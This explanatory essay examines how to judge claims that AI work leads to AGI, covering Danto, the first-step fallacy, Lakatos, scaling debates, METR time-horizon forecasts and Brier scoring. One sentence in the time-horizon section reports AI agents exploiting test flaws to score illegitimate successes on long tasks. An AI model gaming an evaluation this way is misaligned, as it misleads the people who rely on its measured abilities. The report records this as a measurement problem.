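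When independent measures agree, the strength of the evidence depends on what they agree about. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen ways of finding the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas, from the jiggling of particles in water to the blue of the sky. They gave nearly the same number, and most remaining sceptics accepted that molecules were real. But Perrin knew in advance, from theory, that all of these methods should give the same number.

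No theory predicts what automation rate should go with an index score of 166, so AI measures can agree on which models are better and whether progress is speeding up, but not yet on by how much. For example, Epoch's index and the time horizon published by METR, an independent evaluator, both show progress speeding up in 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90 percent on the first and 40 percent on the second. If a new model beats its predecessor on exams, freelance projects, staff tasks and unfamiliar games, and the gains hold up on new questions, its makers can fairly say that it is more capable across a wide range of work. They would still need a separate argument to say what fraction of the way to AGI it has come, or that abilities none of these tests covers will also improve.

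## Judging whether current work leads to the goal

A lab needs more than good test results to justify calling its work "pre-AGI" or "on the path to AGI". These labels depend on assumptions about the future, so an assessor has to identify those assumptions and look for current evidence for or against them.

### What "pre-AGI" assumes

In the 1960s, the philosopher Arthur Danto used the Thirty Years War to explain what he called narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to later ones. The war followed an incident in May 1618, when Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. Nobody could have said that day that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long it would last. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on his argument, retells his thought experiment about an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that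 happens as it happens. The Chronicler's record for 1618 would include the fall from the window, but it couldn't include the sentence "The Thirty Years War begins".

"Pre-AGI" has the same structure, since it describes a system that exists now by its relation to a later event. Danto was writing about historians, so applying his idea to AI companies goes beyond anything he claimed, but the fit is close. When OpenAI offered to license its "pre-AGI technologies" in 2019, even an outsider with access to all its code and results could not have checked whether the label was true in any interesting sense, because that depended on what came later.

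According to *What did Danto show?*, Danto's cases differ from ordinary ignorance because gathering more information about the present doesn't help, and we have to wait for later events. For example, when a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell at the time whether a new species has begun. The paper adds that people may also lack the concept they need, as astronomers did when they photographed black holes before anyone knew what a black hole was. Similarly, people in 2060 may regard some neglected technique of 2026 as the decisive step toward AGI, for reasons that nobody can state yet.

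The paper also concludes that all this has little practical importance, since everyone knows that unsettled questions have to wait. That is a fair reply to anyone who would use Danto to dismiss every claim about direction. Several weaker readings of "pre-AGI" are open to a speaker now:

- "This isn't AGI yet." That is true of an early language model, and equally true of an abacus.
- "We built this while trying to build AGI." That is a statement of intent, and company records can support it.
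- "If AGI comes from language models, this will turn out to have been an early stage." That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether AGI will come from language models.
- "AGI will probably come from this line of work." That is a forecast, and present evidence can make it more or less likely.

Only the last reading gives an investor or a regulator much to act on, and it needs the most support. Doctors can justifiably call some bowel growths precancerous, even though most never become cancer, because they have followed many patients and know roughly how often such growths turn into cancer. Geoffrey Irving's driver to the Bay Area likewise has a road that other people have already driven. Nobody has seen a technology turn into AGI, so a lab has to argue from something else, and there are three well-known arguments that steady improvement isn't enough.

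### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, saw his colleagues become convinced that a working system was close after solving many problems in the first year. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the solved problems were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and that the few left were very hard. Bar-Hillel later called this mistake the first-step fallacy. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, repeats its best-known illustration, from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

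The reasoning under attack goes like this:

1. A program now does something that used to require human intelligence.
2. All intelligent abilities lie on one continuum, with human intelligence further along it.
3. So the program is a step towards human intelligence, and more work of the same kind will get us there.

Dreyfus rejected the idea of a continuum and divided intelligent activity into four areas, including simple formal games such as noughts and crosses, and informal activities such as understanding ordinary language. He argued that success in one area gave no reason to expect success in another. He also thought AI researchers had misplaced the burden of proof. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early AI anthology, had written that nobody had demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". To show that the same argument could defend alchemy, Dreyfus rewrote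 their passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone.

Google DeepMind still assumes something like a continuum. Burnell and colleagues explain that its 2023 framework treats intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct", which is almost the phrase Dreyfus used for the error. But using a continuous scale doesn't commit anyone to the fallacy. Height is continuous, and a monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree is about 30 metres nearer to the moon when the moon is overhead, but it can't climb any higher. The important question is whether a method will reach its limit before it reaches the goal, and no scale of ability can show that, however good it is.

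Dreyfus's own forecasts drew much criticism. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had also written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and a program called MacHack later beat him, as The New York Review of Books noted. More seriously, he called informal activities, including the translation of natural language, "totally intractable" for digital computers. Computers now translate well enough that millions of people rely on them.

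Dreyfus was partly right about the method, though. He expected that the programs of his day, which followed rules written by people, would have to give way to something very different. Today's language models were not developed from those programs. They are networks that learn billions of connection strengths from data, but they run on ordinary digital hardware, which he thought impossible.

Another reply is that work that doesn't lead directly to AGI can still teach researchers something they need later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out that work on narrow goals such as playing games later helped to advance machine intelligence. That is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify calling each result a step towards AGI when it appears.

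Mitchell lists three systems that people had described as first steps toward AGI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3. The methods behind Deep Blue and Watson didn't lead to today's general systems, but GPT-3 is a direct ancestor of GPT-6 Astra. Already in 2020, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code, although nobody had built it specifically for any of these tasks, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Abilities that the designers didn't deliberately put in are therefore better evidence that a method leads toward AGI than a brilliant result on one task, though they still don't show the method's limits.

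One can believe that current work leads toward AGI without committing the fallacy. In *AGI Progress Report*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls recent work exciting baby steps towards AGI and describes a year of progress on what might be "a 50- or 100-year journey". He doesn't treat the excitement as evidence that the journey is short.

### When the parts only work together

The first-step fallacy makes progress look greater than it is. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has argued that the opposite can happen too. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, ask readers to imagine that AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. Their argument has three steps:

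1. With limited computing power, general intelligence depends on several components working together, which they call cognitive synergy.
2. For any particular task, somebody can build a simple specialised program that beats an incomplete general system.
3. So on any test of partial progress, the specialised program will beat the system that is really on its way to AGI.

A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each of the ten parts works at a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the whole system performs at *q*¹⁰. The system then performs at 0.001 when every part is at 0.5, at 0.11 when every part is at 0.8, and at 0.60 when every part is at 0.95. A lab could therefore do excellent work on the parts for years with little to show for it, and then appear to succeed suddenly.

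Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that a lack of impressive intermediate results may not mean that researchers are on the wrong path. That would follow if their premises were true, but it's dangerous for a research group to believe this about itself, because a project on the wrong path also lacks impressive results. They acknowledge that they "haven't proved anything" and write that they would celebrate if somebody found a convincing measure.

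Russell Wallace, a reader of the essay, proposed testing a system on many different tasks, since a specialised program can't win at every one. Goertzel answered that the result would depend on how testers weighted the tasks. Another reader, Richard Loosemore, wanted to see how a system had learned a skill as well as whether it had the skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Wallace's suggestion seems better to me.

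because testers can publish results under several weightings, whereas a faked history is hard to detect.

The claim that a specialised program will always win has not held up well. Goertzel and Wigmore listed tests that some researchers in 2011 thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, including answering questions about a story, completing an elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Language models can now do the reading tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games. The same general model does all of this. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, also on their list, is a harder case because it needs a body.

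Cognitive synergy may still be real. If lasting memory is the only missing component, adding it could improve the other components, and current test scores understate how close AGI is. If several other components are also missing, adding memory might do very little. Those scores are consistent with both possibilities.

Goertzel (2014) thought that measures of partial progress were controversial, but that human-level AGI might be fairly easy to recognise once it arrived. The arguments about Astra suggest that he was too optimistic about recognising it.

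### A maze that punishes heading for the exit

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied a different danger, that chasing a goal can lead researchers away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such goals to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart achieves nothing, and you have to push them together first, which looks like getting more stuck. Their argument runs as follows:

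1. A measure of progress rewards whatever looks closest to the goal.
2. The route to an ambitious goal may pass through stages that look no closer to it, or even farther away.
3. So people who keep only what scores well will throw those stages away and end up at a dead end.

They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for nearby walls, four that worked as a compass towards the goal, and a small neural network to steer it. A program bred the networks over many generations, copying the more successful ones with small random changes. In one version, success meant finishing close to the goal:

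score = constant − distance from the goal

In the other version, which they call novelty search, the program ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new:

novelty = average distance to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present

As a check, the researchers also ran a version that picked robots at random. The mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal.

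| Maze | Rewarded for closeness | Rewarded for novelty | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | — |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. The robots kept gathering in the dead ends nearest the goal. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts.

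In the last row, the maze had no outer walls, so robots could find endless new places to finish by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search nearly always failed. It had worked in the closed maze because the number of places to go was limited. The space of possible AI research is also unbounded, so the experiment is weak support for telling labs to forget about AGI and try whatever is new.

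If a robot is scored on how close it gets to its goal, its score can rise as it drives into a dead end, until it reaches the wall. We would similarly expect benchmark scores to rise on the right path to AGI and on many wrong ones, until progress stops, so rising scores alone don't show that current work leads to AGI.

AI research differs from the maze in that many groups search at once, and people can think ahead and turn back. Still, its recent history includes a good example of an unexpected stepping stone. DeepMind set out to build general intelligence and concentrated on agents that learned by trial and error, often in games. A team at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and first tested it on translation. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI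 worked out how to scale up the design and sell it, and Google had to catch up. But OpenAI was also aiming at AGI, so the case supports pursuing several approaches more than it supports giving up the goal.

### Lakatos's test for a research programme

Rising scores can't show whether current work leads to AGI or to a dead end, so an assessor needs other evidence. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its predictions. In his sense, a programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return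 around the end of 1758, and it did.

The hard core of the scaling programme is that general learning methods get more capable as developers give them more computing power and data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide this into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim concerns a model's loss, its average error when it predicts data it hasn't seen:

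loss = *a* × compute^(−*k*)

Here *a* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report values of *k* between 0.07 and 0.35 for different kinds of task. Halving the loss takes about seven times as much compute at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. The prediction is testable because a larger model's loss could turn out to be off the curve. Developers have relied on such curves to plan expensive training runs, and the curves have held over a very wide range, which counts as progress by Lakatos's standard.

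The strong claim is that new abilities will appear as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute it, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. They also cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly only because of how testers scored them. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 95 percent, its score jumps from 0.1 to 60 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the ten-component example.

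AGI depends on the strong claim, so the successful predictions about loss support it only indirectly. The many abilities that appeared are also evidence, but they would be stronger evidence if researchers had predicted them.

Developers have also changed the programme by adding a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and code. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The change implies that models should improve fastest where a computer can grade the answer, a new prediction that outsiders can check. The results of 2026 fit this prediction well, with language models solving open problems in mathematics while still failing many ordinary office tasks. By Lakatos's test, the change therefore looks progressive rather than just a patch for the limits of plain scaling. However, it also suggests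 that the method will do least for work that nobody can grade automatically, which counts against the claim about AGI.

An assessor should worry more if the hard core shifts from "scaling will be enough" to "scaling plus some further ideas will be enough", because the second claim is so vague that almost no result could count against it. A supporter can avoid this problem by naming the ideas.

The rival programmes have made bold promises, but have fewer results to judge:

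- **World models.** Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs wants systems that learn how the world works and predict the effects of actions, without predicting every word or pixel. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, moved objects that it had not seen before. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion.
- **Learning from experience.** David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He hopes to produce superintelligence without using human data. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which taught itself to beat a top chess program, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.
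- **Neurosymbolic AI.** Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs combines language models with explicit concepts and rules. The company described how its system proposed a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, so the example doesn't show an advantage over ordinary language models.

Lakatos thought critics should be lenient with young research programmes. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a neutral category, "stagnant", for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating, but it seems too early to apply even that label to companies this new.

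Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that the test can't establish when to abandon a programme, since a degenerating one can always recover. Neural networks are an example. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early network, the perceptron, to walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such networks could do, and funding for AI soon fell. Mitchell recounts that networks came back around 2010 with more data and faster chips. Anyone who applied Lakatos's test in 1975 would have rejected the approach that now dominates the field. The test is therefore a good way to judge a programme's record but a much less reliable way to predict its future.

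### Who thinks scaling is enough

People who argue about whether "scaling leads to AGI" often mean different things by "scaling". Some mean only making present models larger, while others include any new training methods researchers invent along the way. Their positions are easier to compare by looking at what each person thinks is missing.

| Who and when | What they think is still missing |
|---|---|
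| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, spring 2026 | Apparently nothing fundamental, since text models are "going to go to AGI" |
| Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 | One breakthrough in continual learning, plus ordinary research and engineering |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Perhaps only some innovation, with a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are needed |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI, 2025 | New research ideas, tried out on very large computers |
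| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, 2025 | A different kind of system, because scaling language models won't reach human level |

Hassabis, Sutskever, and Khoja and Hiscott all take seriously the possibility that size alone won't be enough, though they differ about how much else it will take. The usual division into believers and sceptics overstates their disagreement. Brockman sounds surer than any of them, but his company is hedging. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs.

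Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often quote, observed that general methods using a lot of computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. The two views are consistent because text written by people is also a form of human knowledge, so methods that rely on it may eventually lose to more general ones.

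The best-known survey on the question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), AAAI president Francesca Rossi led a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 researchers answered its survey. Of these, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which TechSpot presented as growing scepticism about the industry's main strategy. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77 percent gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly.

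The survey is a useful record of opinion at the time, but people often read too much into it. A respondent who expected AGI after one more breakthrough and one who expected it to take a century could both have honestly answered "unlikely." AAAI (2025) reports that 67 percent of respondents were in academia and 19 percent in companies, so most worked outside the labs that train the largest models. They were therefore less likely to have a financial interest in scaling, but also less likely to have seen unreleased results. They also answered before GPT-5 was released.

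### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics have made predictions too, and some of them are now old enough to check.

Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and stood by its argument in an essay for Fortune (2025). If "a wall" meant that progress would soon stop, he was wrong. Since then, the same broad family of methods has produced systems that solve open mathematical problems and match professionals on about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. Marcus also argued that enlarging models would not be enough on its own. That claim has held up better, because developers also added reasoning training and better algorithms.

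François Chollet made a more specific criticism in 2024. He argued that larger language models were not getting much better at adapting to new problems, and pointed to their poor scores on his first ARC benchmark. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on it at its most expensive setting, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-4o. Chollet called this a genuine advance, and noted that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have achieved it. He was right about plain scaling, but the gap he had identified narrowed much faster than his earlier criticism suggested it would. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 narrowed it further.

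Self-driving cars followed a slower version of this pattern. Several companies had promised them for 2020, and Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with the companies' failure to deliver. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles. The companies were badly wrong about the date, but the problem was within reach of present methods.

LeCun's prediction that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" is still untested, because no leading lab is just scaling them. His more interesting claim is that predicting text doesn't give a model a proper understanding of the world. Transformer describes two studies of this question and calls the evidence mixed. In one, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In the other, researchers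 trained models on driving directions in New York until they predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the map the models had learned was full of streets that couldn't exist. The New York result is more worrying for claims that current work is heading toward AGI, because it shows that a model can score almost perfectly with a bad map of the city.

Sceptics have thus been better at identifying gaps in models' abilities than at predicting how long those gaps would last. Their current list is worth taking seriously, but the gaps on it may not last either. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in 2025 the AAAI panel listed long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world as gaps. Planning has clearly improved, since agents now finish projects that take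 people many hours, though they still lose track of the goal on longer and vaguer ones.

Vision was improving quickly when Khoja and Hiscott assessed it in October 2025. On part of the SPACE test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5, fifteen months later, scored 70.8 percent, against a human average of 88.9 percent. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix this as well. LeCun would expect it to be much harder, so later scores on this kind of test are a good way to decide between the two views.

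Models also need far more experience than people do. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, which is more than six million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars could drive long before they reached that total. But those two factors are unlikely to account for all of it.

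Continual learning remains the clearest gap, because language models still stop learning when training ends. Keeping notes helps, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, but reading them doesn't change the model itself. Dario Amodei has suggested updating a model's connection strengths while it works, which would be a modest extension of present methods. LeCun and Silver are pursuing larger changes, and some people expect AI systems to find the missing idea themselves.

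How researchers close this gap will be strong evidence about whether today's work was leading to AGI. If something like Amodei's suggestion succeeds, labs' current claims to be heading toward AGI will look well founded. If the solution has little in common with language models, those models may turn out to have been real progress that didn't lead to AGI. A lab that says it is on the path to AGI can make the claim testable by saying in advance which kind of solution it expects.

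## Setting dates and milestones, and grading them

A lab whose goal is years away can still commit to something others can check, either by forecasting when it will reach the goal or by promising an intermediate result sooner. OpenAI has done both. In October 2025 Sam Altman promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in August 2026 he forecast a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. Altman didn't explain the basis for his forecast. Many other forecasters extend a trend, and their dates can depend as much on what they count as success as on the trend.

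### Extending a trend to a date

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is METR's chart of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a given rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
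2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at any length of task.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for the tasks it completes.

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for the period after 2023, as of October 2026, as about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. A forecaster who wants a date also needs a starting point and a target:

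waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that takes about 490 days, so a model should reach the target in June 2027. A newer model would be a better starting point, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

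Requiring higher reliability makes the forecast date later, even with the same model and trend. Opus 4.6's reported horizon at 80 percent reliability is only about 70 minutes, so reaching a horizon of one work month would take 7.2 more doublings.

| Required success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | A model reaches 167 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours | 129 days | June 2027 |
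| 50 percent | 12 hours | 104 to 158 days | March to September 2027 |
| 50 percent | 12 hours | 7 months | April 2028 |
| 80 percent | 70 minutes | 129 days | August 2028 |
| 80 percent | 70 minutes | 104 to 158 days | February 2028 to March 2029 |

Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent delays the date by 14 months, twice the width of the range produced at 50 percent by uncertainty about the doubling time. And 80 percent is still a low standard for much paid work. If METR's curve kept exactly the same shape up to 99 percent, Opus 4.6's horizon at that success rate would be about 20 seconds. That figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But the figure illustrates how little an employer who needs the work done right can learn from a 50 percent horizon.

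The calculation also assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate. METR describes their trends as very similar. But *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about 5.5. For Opus 4.6, six months later, the ratio is about 10. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so the increase could be an artefact of that change. If the gap is in fact widening, the dates for 80 percent reliability are too early.

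### How solid the horizon trend is

The doubling time has held up fairly well when other people have reanalysed the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the forecast dates by about five months.

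Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Metavert mentions that, on review, METR judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on these long tasks to be illegitimate because the agent had exploited a flaw in the test.

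The amount of progress represented by a doubling of the time horizon also varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from 12 hours to 167 could turn out to be easy or hard.

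Even a model that reached 167 hours on schedule would not necessarily be an AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR compares its agents to a new hire who lacks background knowledge of the project. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who wants a date for AGI also has to explain when models will have the kind of judgment that designing useful tests requires, which can't be predicted from the horizon trend.

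### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a record that seems to show progress speeding up much more sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, which is a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. Perplexity expresses this error as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this kind of prediction, and he wants labs to adopt perplexity as a shared measure.

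The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

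Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary research produced gains at once. Over the nine months after February, the new rate gives a fall of about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed work don't obviously account for all of that, but the old rate would have been higher without the delay, and gw also points to larger training runs. If gw is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

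But two broad capability indexes have stayed on trend over the same period, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Conversely, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

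Disagreements like this are common. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, three of its four measures showed an acceleration and the fourth followed a single straight line. A forecaster who sees a recent bend in a trend should therefore give two dates, one assuming the new rate continues and one assuming the old rate returns.

Researchers can't use the loss record to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for the much nearer-term task of forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

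### Past forecasts and present ones

AI researchers have been setting dates since the field was young. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

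All three forecasts were wrong, but the chess forecast was the most useful because it named an event and a year, so its failure was clear to everyone in 1968. Minsky's phrase "substantially solved" left him more room to argue. The forecasters' record is a good reason to distrust confident dates from people building the technology, but a weaker reason to think that every early date is wrong, because it would have looked just as discouraging a year before a forecast came true.

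Today's forecasts differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June. The dates would be later without that assumption. For example, someone who gives the event an 80 percent chance of happening this century, with a midpoint of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050.

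The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario AI 2027, expects a different event much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters put the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI itself.

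The two groups probably disagree. Both could be right, since a system might be very good at AI research and still bad at accounting, but a gap of more than twenty years would be surprising if that system could work on its own weaknesses. The institute's panel also answered half a year before METR made its estimate, which has wide margins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

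People inside the labs expect faster progress than the public does. In surveys from August 2026, published by Anthropic that October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about how fast it would improve. Staff have seen more of the research, but they also work for a company whose value depends on it. The surveys can't show how much each of these affects staff forecasts, but the forecasts can be scored when their dates arrive.

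### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score a forecast is with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather predictions:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

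Suppose that four people each make ten forecasts, and that eight of the ten events happen.

| What the forecaster says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50 percent every time | 0.25 |
| 99 percent every time | 0.20 |
| 80 percent every time | 0.16 |
| 95 percent for the eight that happen, 20 percent for the two that don't | 0.01 |

The person who says 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated confidence implies. The last person scores better by knowing which events are likely. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

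AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If Altman had put a 90 percent probability on his forecast for the end of 2026 and it failed, he might have been badly overconfident or just unlucky, since even well-calibrated forecasts at 90 percent fail one time in ten. But he gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a score for his forecast.

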